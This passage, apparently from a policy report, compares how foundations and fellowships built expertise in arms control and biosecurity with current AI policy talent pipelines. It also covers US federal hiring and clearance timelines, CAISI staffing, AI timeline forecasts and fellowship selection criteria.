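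Two later programmes were more like today's AI fellowships and courses. Since 1987 the Scoville fellowship has paid recent graduates to work for several months at peace and security organisations in Washington. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, opened in 1989 to train specialists in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Its director, William Potter, started out as an expert on the Soviet Union. According to his biography in *End of an Era* (Bidgood and Potter, 2021), he has been a delegate at every meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1995. A one-year fellowship can't provide that kind of experience, but it may be how someone starts to gain it.

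The effect of this training is hard to see in the number of weapons. The world's nuclear arsenal kept growing until 1986, thirteen years after Ford's first grants, so anyone who judged the university centres by the size of the arsenal in 1980 would have called them a failure. The superpowers did agree to limit some weapons in those thirteen years.

### The Harvard study and the Nunn–Lugar law

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, then met Gorbachev in Moscow and came home worried that the Soviet government would lose control of its roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, wanted to send the Soviets $1 billion in humanitarian aid. They combined their proposals in an amendment to the annual defence bill. The White House gave them little support, and many members of Congress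 saw the money as foreign aid to an old enemy. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the amendment on 13 November.

Researchers at Harvard had been studying the same danger. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) examined how political collapse could break the Soviet system for controlling its weapons, and recommended an American assistance programme. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, funded the work as part of a joint project by Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution. The team produced the study between the coup and November, about the length of a GovAI fellowship. But its lead author, Ashton Carter, was a physicist who had already worked on nuclear weapons policy for years.

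Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, reconstructed what happened next from participants' memoirs, foundation records and earlier studies. On 19 November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, arranged for Carter to brief Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of Brookings also attended. The senators' aides were working on a similar plan, and Carter stayed behind with three of them to draft a bill. Two days later he repeated the briefing for 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate then voted 86 to 8 to make $500 million of Pentagon money available to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, and President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 12 December.

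The participants' memories don't always match. In their memoir, Carter and Perry date the Senate vote to 28 November. A National Defense University case study gives 25 November, which is much more likely because the 28th was Thanksgiving Day. The accounts also differ on whose office the first meeting was in.

By the end of 2009, the Nunn–Lugar programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 land-based intercontinental missiles and 651 submarine-launched missiles. It kept its support through four American presidencies, according to Russia Matters, a website run by the Belfer Center.

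Several of the researchers later held high office. Perry became Bill Clinton's defence secretary and Carter became an assistant secretary directly responsible for the programme, so they now had to make their own idea work. Carter became defence secretary in 2015. Kurt Campbell, who also worked on the study, was deputy secretary of state under Joe Biden. Not all of this was the result of foundation grants. Perry had already been a senior Pentagon official in the 1970s, and would have been a strong candidate for a government post without Carnegie's help.

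### How much credit the researchers deserve

The failed Nunn–Aspin amendment allows a rough comparison that most policy stories lack. Congress rejected that plan, senators heard Carter's briefing, and Congress passed a similar plan, all within weeks. Several senators who had opposed the first plan changed their minds. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen Senate opinion turn so quickly.

Other things had changed besides the briefing. Lugar's support made the plan bipartisan, and the new bill concentrated on weapons rather than humanitarian aid. Soviet officials were also asking for help in person. Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister for atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its weapons. Lugar later suggested that warnings like this had brought about the law. But Mikhailov made his appeal in late October, about three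 weeks before Nunn and Aspin gave up, so it can't have been enough by itself.

Soskis thinks Nunn might eventually have passed something similar without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast. The Soviet Union ceased to exist two weeks after Bush signed the law, so a few months' delay could have mattered a great deal. The fairest estimate seems to be that the researchers got the law passed sooner. They probably also gave Congress a better plan, but Soskis hadn't established how many of the study's recommendations went into the bill.

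The meeting on 19 November also depended on years of earlier contact. Carnegie had been funding research and meetings on avoiding nuclear war since 1983. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Nunn and Lugar already took part in a Carnegie-funded group of experts that met regularly to discuss the spread of dangerous weapons. A former member of the Harvard project told another researcher that the experts and the senators might never have connected without these relationships, and that the Harvard team needed the senators' skill to turn its ideas into law.

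Carter worked at a university, and the aides who drafted the bill with him were Senate staff. None of the main figures was a fellow in a senator's office. The case is therefore better evidence for long-term research centres and regular contact with a few interested legislators than for one-year placements. It also supports employing permanent staff who can recognise a good idea and turn it into legislation within days.

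Critics of private funding could find much to object to in Carnegie's role. The foundation paid for the research, arranged the meeting, and subsidised a trip to Russia and Ukraine in March 1992 for Carter, Perry and four senators. After the trip, Nunn and Lugar persuaded Congress to let the programme pay for other things, including housing for former Soviet missile officers. Carnegie had no financial interest in any of this, but it had clear views on what American policy should be and helped bring that policy about.

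### What happened when MacArthur left

Foundations lost interest in arms control after the Cold War, and some of those that stayed or returned later left. The Hewlett Foundation started a nuclear programme in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). The MacArthur Foundation had supported the field since the 1980s and became its largest remaining funder. It gave just over $100 million between 2015 and 2020, then decided to leave and spend about $30 million more as it withdrew, as it explained in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*.

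MacArthur had reorganised its nuclear grants as a "Big Bet", a time-limited programme with a midpoint review. One goal was for countries to commit by 2030 to negotiating an agreement on the materials used in nuclear weapons. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, the foundation said it could not see how to meet its goals in time. It had asked outside evaluators to measure progress towards that agreement and a more stable nuclear order, but research grants have only a modest influence on either, and a hostile president can undo their effects. If Ford had used a similar test in 1978, it would have had a good case for ending its funding at Harvard, and Carter's team might have had no centre to work in by 1991.

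For the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. About half of the interviews were with grant recipients. They don't give a count of lost jobs, but their findings suggest what happened to people and expertise:

- Nearly half of the ten central organisations that MacArthur supported found some replacement money. Most still worried about how they would keep working as before.
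- A few grant recipients noticed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.
- The same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers struggled to establish themselves.

MacArthur spent $5.5 million of its final grants on bringing new people and organisations into nuclear security. Some participants found staff jobs, but the funding that might have paid their future salaries was about to end. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reported in 2024 that nuclear security faced the worst difficulties of all the fields MacArthur was leaving.

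A field can survive this kind of loss for a while, because experienced people keep their knowledge and some have secure university jobs. The damage appears later, when they retire and the people who should have replaced them are working on something else. Doty and Bundy worried about the same problem in the early 1970s.

AI policy is also vulnerable to a major donor losing interest. If Dustin Moskovitz and his wife did, many fellowships, including Horizon's, could shrink at once. Endowments like Ford's at Harvard are one way to protect a field against this. An endowed centre can outlast the donor's interest in the subject, but the donor gives up the power to stop paying for poor work.

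### Biosecurity before and after the Sloan Foundation

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation spent $44.1 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010. It began funding this work before the anthrax attacks of 2001, when few other private donors were interested. The money supported a research centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which later became the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It also paid for police training through Interpol and for an influential National Academies committee report on dangerous biological research.

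The Sloan Foundation says on its website that it drew so much attention to biological threats that US government funding for biodefence grew by more than 2,000% over the decade. The anthrax attacks, which killed five people and frightened the country, are a much better explanation for most of that growth. Sloan's programme director, Paula Olsiewski, was more careful in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), where she said that political pressure to prepare for bioterrorism rises after an attack and fades when several years pass without one.

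Olsiewski herself made the narrower and more believable claim that Sloan's work was part of the reason the government wrote guidance on tracking orders for potentially dangerous DNA. Anyone can look up the genetic sequence of smallpox, so it matters whether companies that make DNA to order check what they are selling. Sloan had paid people to work on this technical problem for years before most officials had heard of it, and officials could use the results when they wanted a policy.

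The National Academies report had less success. It correctly identified types of experiment that deserve special caution, including attempts to change which species a virus can infect, but this did not stop the National Institutes of Health from later funding research to make H5N1 bird flu spread among ferrets. A government advisory board at first opposed publishing the results, but journals eventually published them.

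There is little independent evidence on the programme as a whole. The fullest account is *Preparing for Bioterrorism* (Gronvall, 2012), written by a researcher at the Pittsburgh centre and published by the centre, one of Sloan's main grant recipients. Readers can use it to learn what the money bought, but should be cautious about its praise.

Other donors did not quickly replace Sloan's funding when it left biosecurity. Carnegie and MacArthur had already stopped funding the field. In an early review, GiveWell could identify only one philanthropic funder with a dedicated biosecurity programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which had spent about $1.5 million on the subject in 2011, compared with Sloan's average of more than $4 million a year. By 2018 the field had another large donor, Open Philanthropy, but it belonged to the same small group that later funded AI policy.

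Carnegie's experience suggests that experts have limited influence when governments disagree. In 2000 its board approved grants to strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons, which had no system for checking whether countries obeyed it. The negotiations continued to stall, and Carnegie moved its support to other work (Carnegie Corporation, 2009). The United States rejected the draft inspection agreement in 2001, and more or better-trained advocates would probably not have changed that.

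### The biosecurity fellowship and COVID-19

The Center for Health Security launched its Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship in 2012. The first class had 25 members, drawn from medicine, public health, government, universities and companies, according to the centre's *2012 Annual Report* (2012). The ten-month fellowship is part-time, and fellows keep their jobs. They attend two workshops, one near Washington and one abroad, and a symposium with former fellows. The centre pays for travel, meals and accommodation. More than 300 people applied for the 2025 class and the centre accepted 31, so admission is competitive, though far less so than at GovAI.

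More than 330 people have completed the fellowship, according to the centre's announcement of its 2026 class. The centre's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship* page lists their names and employers by class, but the employers appear to be those they had when they were selected, so the list doesn't show what the fellowship did for them. Of the 30 members of the 2019 class, about 12 worked for government bodies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Nigeria's disease control agency. They were well placed to help when the pandemic began a few months later, but most would have been in those jobs anyway.

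Neil Vora, a 2018 biosecurity fellow, helped lead New York City's contact tracing during the pandemic. When he became a fellow, he was already a CDC officer working with the city's health department. He had also been through the Epidemic Intelligence Service, a two-year CDC programme that offers much longer and more practical training in tracking disease than the fellowship. The fellowship may have given him useful contacts, but it would be a mistake to credit it with his work in New York.

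The centre doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of what its fellows did during COVID-19, the hardest test the biosecurity field has faced. In October 2019, the centre and two partners published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. The index measured capacities such as laboratories and plans, but it couldn't measure whether political leaders would use them well. A country can have many trained experts and still respond badly if its leaders don't listen to them or can't agree on what to do.

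The CDC started the Epidemic Intelligence Service in 1951 to supply disease specialists to federal, state and local health agencies, according to *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*. New officers take about four weeks of classes and then learn on the job. The programme's long-term aim is for them to become public health leaders. The government selects, employs and pays the officers, so unlike the private fellowships, the programme depends on Congress and the president rather than on a foundation's strategy review.

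### How far the comparison with AI goes

Governments owned the nuclear weapons that arms control experts studied, and employed many of the people who designed them. The US Energy Department could therefore send engineers from its own laboratories to help make Russian storage sites safer under the Nunn–Lugar programme. In AI, companies own the most capable models and employ most of the people who understand them in detail. To inspect an AI developer now, the United States would have to hire experts away from the industry, train new ones or rely on the company's own staff.

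This makes outside experts more useful for AI policy, but also harder to keep. Few companies in 1991 would have paid Ashton Carter several times his Harvard salary to work on missile security, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for people who understand both AI and government. If a large donor left AI policy, many of the field's specialists could find well-paid work, unlike the newcomers who left the nuclear field, but much of their expertise would then go to the companies the government is trying to regulate.

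The Harvard researchers didn't have direct access to Soviet weapons either. They learned a lot through years of contact with Soviet scholars and officials, some of whom wanted American help. AI policy researchers could build similar relationships with engineers at AI companies. But Soviet officials in 1991 were asking Congress for help with a problem they couldn't afford to solve. A company that thinks a proposed rule will help its rivals has much less reason to be frank.

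Arms control also had eighteen years between Ford's first grants and the Nunn–Lugar law, so its example offers little reassurance if AI policy has less time. The study took only a few months, so a field that already has experienced people can respond quickly to an emergency. AI policy has far fewer people with a decade's experience, and a new fellowship cannot produce them quickly.

Emergencies mattered in both arms control and biosecurity. The collapse of the Soviet Union made senators willing to pay for securing its weapons, and the anthrax attacks increased biodefence budgets more than any foundation did. Experts had the most influence when they had a specific proposal ready and politicians suddenly wanted one. The House AI caucus's plan to brief members after serious incidents relies on the same idea. Its success will depend on whether someone has worked out a good policy before the incident,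 and whether members already trust that person.

People who use arms control as a model for AI tend to cite Nunn–Lugar, which is unusually well documented. Soskis found fuller evidence about the donors' influence there than in his other case studies of philanthropy. Many of the sources are accounts by the senators, researchers and foundations involved, who all had reason to be proud of the result. Carnegie's grants for a stronger bioweapons treaty also began with serious people and a sensible aim, but the negotiations failed, and few people write memoirs about failed negotiations. A fair estimate of what a new group of AI experts might achieve would have to count all grants of this kind, successful or not, and no one has published such a count.

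## Whether government careers move fast enough for AI

Ashton Carter had years of nuclear policy work behind him when he briefed senators in 1991. A student who decides today to work on AI policy in a US agency may need three or four years just to get a job there, and will spend some of that time waiting for a personnel office or a background check. Many such students also consider technical AI safety, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to tell when they don't. That field can also require long training, but a beginner can show results much sooner.

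### Policy and technical careers compared

| | AI policy in Washington | Technical AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Often a master's, law degree or doctorate | Often a computing degree or doctorate, though strong published work can replace it |
| Proof of ability | References, writing samples, previous posts | Code, experiments, papers |
| Citizenship | Required for most federal jobs, but not by many think tanks | Usually only the right to work in the country |
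| Pay | $78,000 to $190,000 or more a year in the main fellowships | Usually much higher at AI companies, and closer to policy pay at nonprofits |
| Location | Mostly Washington | Mostly the San Francisco Bay Area and London, with some remote work |
| Time to a first useful post | Under a year for an experienced professional, several years for a student | Months for a strong programmer, five years or more with a doctorate |

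Technical and government careers differ most in how people prove their ability. A programmer can repeat a published experiment over a few weeks of evenings and post code that a researcher who has never met them can run. A congressional aide's best work may be a memo that only one senator read. Employers can't look it up, so they rely on references, degrees and the opinion of someone they trust.

Even a brilliant candidate for a job as a committee aide has to wait until somebody leaves or the committee gets more money. Machine-learning researchers can publish while unemployed, and so can policy researchers, which is one reason GovAI and IAPS have newcomers write papers.

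Degrees help in policy partly because they are easy to check. RAND's AI policy residency lists a doctorate or professional degree, although GovAI's Washington fellowship requires no degree. Technical jobs in government can depend less on degrees than policy jobs do. NIST advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models, and no one could qualify through education. Applicants needed at least a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software, and unpaid work could count. They had two pages to describe it, because reviewers would ignore anything longer.

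Pay makes experts in testing AI models hard for the government to recruit. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that they could easily earn more at a company, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted CAISI to attract them for "tours of duty" rather than whole careers.

Someone undecided between technical work and policy has a reason to start with technical work, because TechCongress and Horizon recruit engineers for policy work, while AI companies rarely hire former congressional aides to run experiments. But an engineer who waits ten years to switch will know little about how congressional committees work.

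### The ordinary federal process

Most permanent agency jobs are in the competitive service, where agencies must follow common rules on eligibility and public advertising, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* explains. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sets those rules.

A manager asks to fill a post. Personnel staff update the job description and advertise it, and applicants send a résumé and usually rate their own skills in a questionnaire. Personnel staff then decide who is qualified, give military veterans the preference the law requires, and send the manager a list of candidates. The manager interviews some of them and picks one. That person gets a tentative offer, goes through background checks, and agrees on a start date.

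The 98-day average that Linos and colleagues cite for this process comes from a 2020 report by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit. The average was 101 days in fiscal year 2024, according to OPM data reported by MeriTalk. FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* suggests it was about 97 days in 2021, so it rose slightly while the Biden administration was trying to reduce it.

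The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) splits the 101 days into 55 from the manager's request to an accepted offer and 46 from acceptance to the first day of work. Applicants may wait less than the full 101 days, because the count starts before the job is advertised. But after accepting, a candidate who also has a company offer may not wait another six weeks to start. The same document reports that 90% of public job announcements relied solely on applicants' self-ratings and a résumé review by personnel staff. For an AI job, someone who has never trained a model may therefore decide which engineers the manager can interview.

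In 2025 the Trump administration's Merit Hiring Plan told agencies to bring their average hiring time below 80 days. OPM was still working towards that target in August 2026, when it urged agencies to use AI to draft job descriptions and screen résumés, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*.

### Direct hire, loans and political appointments

Agencies can avoid parts of this process. CAISI advertised its technical post under direct-hire authority, which agencies may use when there is a severe shortage of candidates. Personnel staff send the manager every applicant who meets the minimum requirements, without ranking them or applying veterans' preference. The job is less secure than an ordinary civil-service post. The agency can extend the appointment to up to four years, and it may impose a one-year trial period. Employment ends after the trial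 unless an official certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest.

Many managers don't use these shortcuts because they haven't heard of them. In fiscal year 2024, 26% of hiring managers did not know which hiring flexibilities they could use, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can also borrow an employee from a university, a state or local government or an eligible nonprofit for up to two years, and can extend the loan for another two. The two employers agree on who pays the salary. This suits a professor who wants to spend a year writing AI standards and then go back to teaching. It isn't open to employees of private companies or to new graduates who have no employer to lend them.

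The president's team chooses political appointees, who can start without a public competition. The most senior appointees need Senate confirmation, which can take months, and nearly all appointees leave when the president does. An appointment may be the fastest way to an influential job, but the candidate needs to know people in the right party at the right time, which a training programme can't arrange.

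### Security clearances

The government has three levels of clearance, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak could do. Some intelligence work requires further approval beyond Top Secret. An agency or government contractor has to sponsor each applicant for a job that needs a clearance, so students can't get cleared in advance to look more employable.

Applicants for a security clearance fill in a long form about their past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records and, for Top Secret, interview the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator then decides whether to trust the applicant with secrets.

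The table's first two rows come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which covers the executive branch. The last row comes from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, and covers employees of defence contractors.

| | Secret | Top Secret | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days | Fastest 90% |
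| Government target | 40 days | 75 days | |
| Contractors, 2026 | 197 days | 243 days | All |

The contractor figures look much worse partly because they include the slowest tenth of cases. In the Top Secret cases, the investigation took 97 of the 243 days and the adjudicator's decision took 126. The executive-branch figure for Top Secret and similar posts has fallen from 220 days in the summer of 2025. All these numbers are rough. The Government Accountability Office found significant reliability problems in the official data (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025).

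Some delays are avoidable. Investigators send back about 3% of cases because of missing fingerprints, incomplete forms or a request for the wrong level of investigation, and each rejection adds 12.5 days on average. Other delays are harder to avoid because many AI researchers have studied abroad or have relatives or co-authors in China, which gives investigators more to check. The backlog also grew in the spring of 2026 as agencies requested more investigations.

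About 80% of new staff can start work after a preliminary check, before the final vetting decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, although only about half of agencies supplied data. For high-risk posts, this check recently took about 24 days. New employees may still have to leave the classified part of the job to someone else for months. The Defense Department takes only about two days to accept someone whom another of its offices has already vetted.

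Many AI policy jobs don't require a security clearance, including most posts in personal offices and think tanks, jobs in state government, and agency work on consumer protection, procurement or public standards. Jobs at the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council do require one, as do many at the Pentagon. Clearances therefore matter for someone who wants to work on how China might steal model files, but not for someone interested in AI and labour law.

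These delays are a problem for deadlines like the 120 days that DiMolfetta reported for the White House's AI task force. An outside expert whose hiring began on the first day and took the average 101 days would have arrived with 19 days left. A Top Secret clearance would probably have been granted after the report was due. The task force will have to rely on people already inside government or on outsiders it can consult without hiring.

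### How 2025 and 2026 changed the way in

On 19 February 2025 President Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which had run for nearly 50 years. It accepted 11.5% of applicants in 2024, and 87% of its fellows took a permanent or fixed-term government job after their two years, according to the Presidential Management Fellows and Alumni's *Congressional Letter Supporting the TALENTS Act (S.1768)*. The fellows and alumni wanted their programme back, and the 87% doesn't show how many would have joined the government anyway. But in the People Lab's study, which included this programme, fellows were much more likely than finalists to hold a government job afterwards. The TALENTS Act would restore the programme and write it into law so that a future president couldn't end it by executive order.

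Many of the agencies these fellows would have joined also shrank. By June 2026 the federal government had 278,000 fewer employees than when Trump took office, including about 16,700 fewer technology specialists, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). Both the cuts and the new hiring have been uneven. Trump's 2027 budget would add staff at the Commerce and Defense departments while cutting Education, Labor and NASA, as The Straits Times' *A year after DOGE, Trump administration is quietly hiring again* reported in April. Because Commerce and Defense do much of the government's AI work, an AI specialist has better prospects than one would expect from the total, though someone who wants to study AI's effects on jobs at the Labor Department has worse ones.

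The administration's main answer is US Tech Force, which it launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. OPM collects and vets the applications, then sends agencies shared lists of candidates any of them can hire. By April 2026 the lists held just over 700 people, mostly software engineers and data scientists, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*.

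Tech Force was designed for speed, but it took about five months to get its first ten employees. In May the programme had made about 200 hires, of whom only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June and 500 by mid-November, half of the goal of 1,000, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's technology chief, Dawn Zimmer, blamed lengthy onboarding, which takes 46 days in ordinary hiring. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily put him on leave. An OPM spokesperson said the programme would reach its goal. The 500 recruits replace about 3% of the technology specialists the government lost.

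Tech Force also recruits managers who take unpaid leave from their companies and can go back afterwards. Its partners include OpenAI, xAI and Palantir, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. AAAS doesn't let its fellows keep a company job this way. A manager who expects to return to a company has an interest in its success, even when the government runs the programme.

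Tech Force doesn't really replace the Presidential Management Fellows programme, because it hires engineers, data scientists, product managers and cybersecurity staff to build and run systems. The old programme took graduates in law, public policy and many other subjects. A policy graduate who wants to write AI rules has therefore lost one of the best ways into an agency.

Scott Kupor, who directs OPM, thinks young people no longer plan 40-year careers and would rather spend two years learning something. Representative Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat, told him at a hearing that the administration had badly undermined the stability that used to attract people, according to FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people’s approach to work*. Both could be right about different people. But two years is short for policy work, because a recruit who spends six months learning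 how an agency writes rules may leave before a rule they worked on takes effect.

OPM now wants at least a third of the government's outside hires to be early-career workers, Newhouse (2026) reported in August in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*. Three months later, Kupor and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked students at Texas Christian University to consider federal jobs. Young workers are losing interest in such jobs, according to Newhouse (2026) in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*.

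### Hiring at the AI testing centre

People who want to do technical work on AI safety in the US government might consider CAISI. It began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden and recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff test what American and foreign models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

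The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lost the job in April 2026, within days of getting it, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and left after three months. In November the centre still had no permanent director, other staff had left, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally.

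Burns's removal should worry technical people who are considering government jobs. Working at a leading AI company is some of the best preparation for testing that company's models, but in his case it seems to be why he lost the job. Applicants for testing jobs will notice his removal, even though a director's post is different from a tester's.

Money limits the number of posts. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would establish it permanently in law and give it $20 million a year, though Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including salary, benefits and office space, $20 million would pay for at most 80 people, and fewer once the centre has paid for computing power.

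### Two timelines

Suppose a computer science graduate starts a master's degree in September 2027 and finishes in May 2029. That summer they apply to TechCongress, which accepts a recent graduate degree in place of work experience, and they join the class that starts in January 2030. They begin useful work in February or March, after orientation and finding a congressional office to work in. The ten-month fellowship ends in October 2030. If they wait until then to apply for an agency job that requires a Top Secret clearance, it would take about 55 days to get and accept an offer and 148 more to get the clearance. They would have full access in late May 2031, three years and eight or nine months after starting the degree.

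Fellows could save about half a year by applying for government jobs during the fellowship and starting work after a preliminary security check. But a hiring freeze at the agency, or a clearance among the slowest tenth, could delay them by much more than that.

An engineer with five years' experience who applies to TechCongress in July 2027 could join the January 2028 class and start work in a congressional office by March, about eight months after applying. This route requires no security clearance and doesn't go through the federal hiring process. An office with an opening could hire the same engineer directly in less time.

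The engineer therefore reaches Congress two years before the graduate. Most of the graduate's delay comes from the master's degree, and far less from the security clearance, so the degree is the first thing to question for someone in a hurry, especially since seasonal fellowships such as GovAI's accept people without a master's.

### What forecasts imply for training juniors

Whether two years matter depends on how fast AI develops. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about artificial general intelligence. The survey's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before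 2100 that such a system exists. If it comes by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

On that forecast, training juniors makes sense. The graduate who gets a cleared job in 2031 would have nearly two decades to become a senior official before the most important decisions, about as long as passed between Ford's first arms control grants and the Nunn–Lugar law. A funder who believes the forecast should pay for degrees, permanent posts and perhaps endowments, and worry much more about whether people stay.

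The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task leading AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that rate held, task length would roughly quadruple while the engineer was getting into Congress. It would double ten or eleven times during the graduate's route to a cleared job, growing by a factor of one or two thousand.

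The second number is too uncertain to take literally, because trends like this can slow down and long tasks are hard to test. But a slow route is still risky. By 2031, AI systems might do most of what a junior analyst does in the first two years, such as checking facts and summarising reports, and Congress or the agencies might have settled the main rules. A funder who believes this forecast should put experienced people in offices now, teach the officials already there, and support newcomers mainly through short courses and fellowships that lead to a job within a year.

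One forecast gives a date for a very demanding milestone and the other gives a rate of progress on tasks, so they are not quite alternatives. AI could transform many kinds of work well before it meets the institute's definition. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a good reason not to plan around 2050 alone.

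Funding junior people can still be worthwhile if very capable AI systems arrive soon, because governments will still need officials who have learned to enforce AI laws, inspect companies and respond to accidents. A three-month fellowship at GovAI's 2026 rate costs $21,000 in stipend, so a funder loses little if the forecast proves wrong. A two-year degree followed by a year's wait for a job depends much more on AI progress being slow, and a student who chooses that route should at least apply for fellowships before enrolling.

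## Whether to select for concern about AI risk or for expertise

Anyone who pays for several years of training has to guess whether the trainee will still be working on AI policy at the end. Some donors would therefore choose people who hold the catastrophic-risk view, the belief that advanced AI could cause very large or irreversible harm and that policy should prioritize preventing it. Their concern gives them a reason to stay when a law firm offers twice the salary, or to keep up with AI when their job in a senator's office is about broadband. Other donors would choose people with tested knowledge of machine learning, export law or another field that policy needs, and let them make up their own minds about the risk.

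Horizon has become the main example in this dispute. In *Samin's shortform*, Mikhail Samin warned readers of an effective altruism forum that Horizon's people are not "x-risk-pilled", slang for convinced that AI could wipe out humanity. He later added that some readers had had different experiences with a minority of them. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, another discussion of the same complaint, one participant claimed that some fellows were working against efforts to reduce the risk. A donor who fears extinction would rather have no fellow than one who persuades a senator to drop a safety rule.

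Supporters of choosing people for their convictions also argue that, as an organisation grows, some staff start to inflate their results or ask to hire people they don't need, because it helps their careers. They expect people who care about the organisation's purpose to be less likely to do this.

Expertise helps fellows earn trust. A fellow who gets a basic fact about chips wrong will find it hard to persuade anyone of anything else. Experts can also catch other people's mistakes before they get into a bill, whereas people who have all read the same essays may share an error without noticing it. Someone replying to Samin also argued that no institute that selected fellows for their fear of extinction would place them as successfully as Horizon does.

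The choice depends largely on whether concern about AI risk keeps people in government, and no programme has published figures comparing how long alumni stay by what they believed when they applied. Concern may not keep them there, because someone who is very worried about AI may decide that the best place to work on it is Anthropic, and BlueDot counts such a job as a success.

### Interest, belief and support for a policy

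Suppose an applicant has spent two years studying how countries could monitor each other's data centres, which shows interest in the subject. She may also believe there is a one in ten chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. An interviewer who knows both facts still can't tell whether she supports a treaty to limit large data centres, because she may think no country would keep to it. People can also support a policy without sharing her belief about the risk, as the China hawks who favour chip export controls do.

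A programme can judge an applicant's interest by what they have read, written or built, but their beliefs are harder to check. Selecting applicants who support a policy makes sense for an advocacy group that is open about its aims, but not for a programme that offers Congress independent advisers.

Published criteria mostly concern ability and interest. The table draws on the Horizon Institute for Public Service's call for its 2026 fellowship, the La Follette School's notice about Horizon's Career Accelerator, GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* and the spring 2027 call from IAPS. The last row comes from *Application Prep Guide*, an unofficial guide to what appears to be an application to 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours openly encourages people to work on reducing AI risk.

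| Programme | Knowledge and ability | Motives and interests |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Subject expertise, which can come from deep self-study | Passion for making a difference |
| Horizon Career Accelerator | Some earlier work or study in AI or policy; good writing | Passion for public service; strong interest in AI policy |
| GovAI, Washington | Relevant expertise, quality of work, judgement | Serious interest in a career helping the world through the transition to advanced AI |
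| IAPS | Good judgement; aptitude for understanding what AI implies | Demonstrated interest and fluency in its subjects |
| 80,000 Hours (unofficial guide) | | Interest or involvement in effective altruism |

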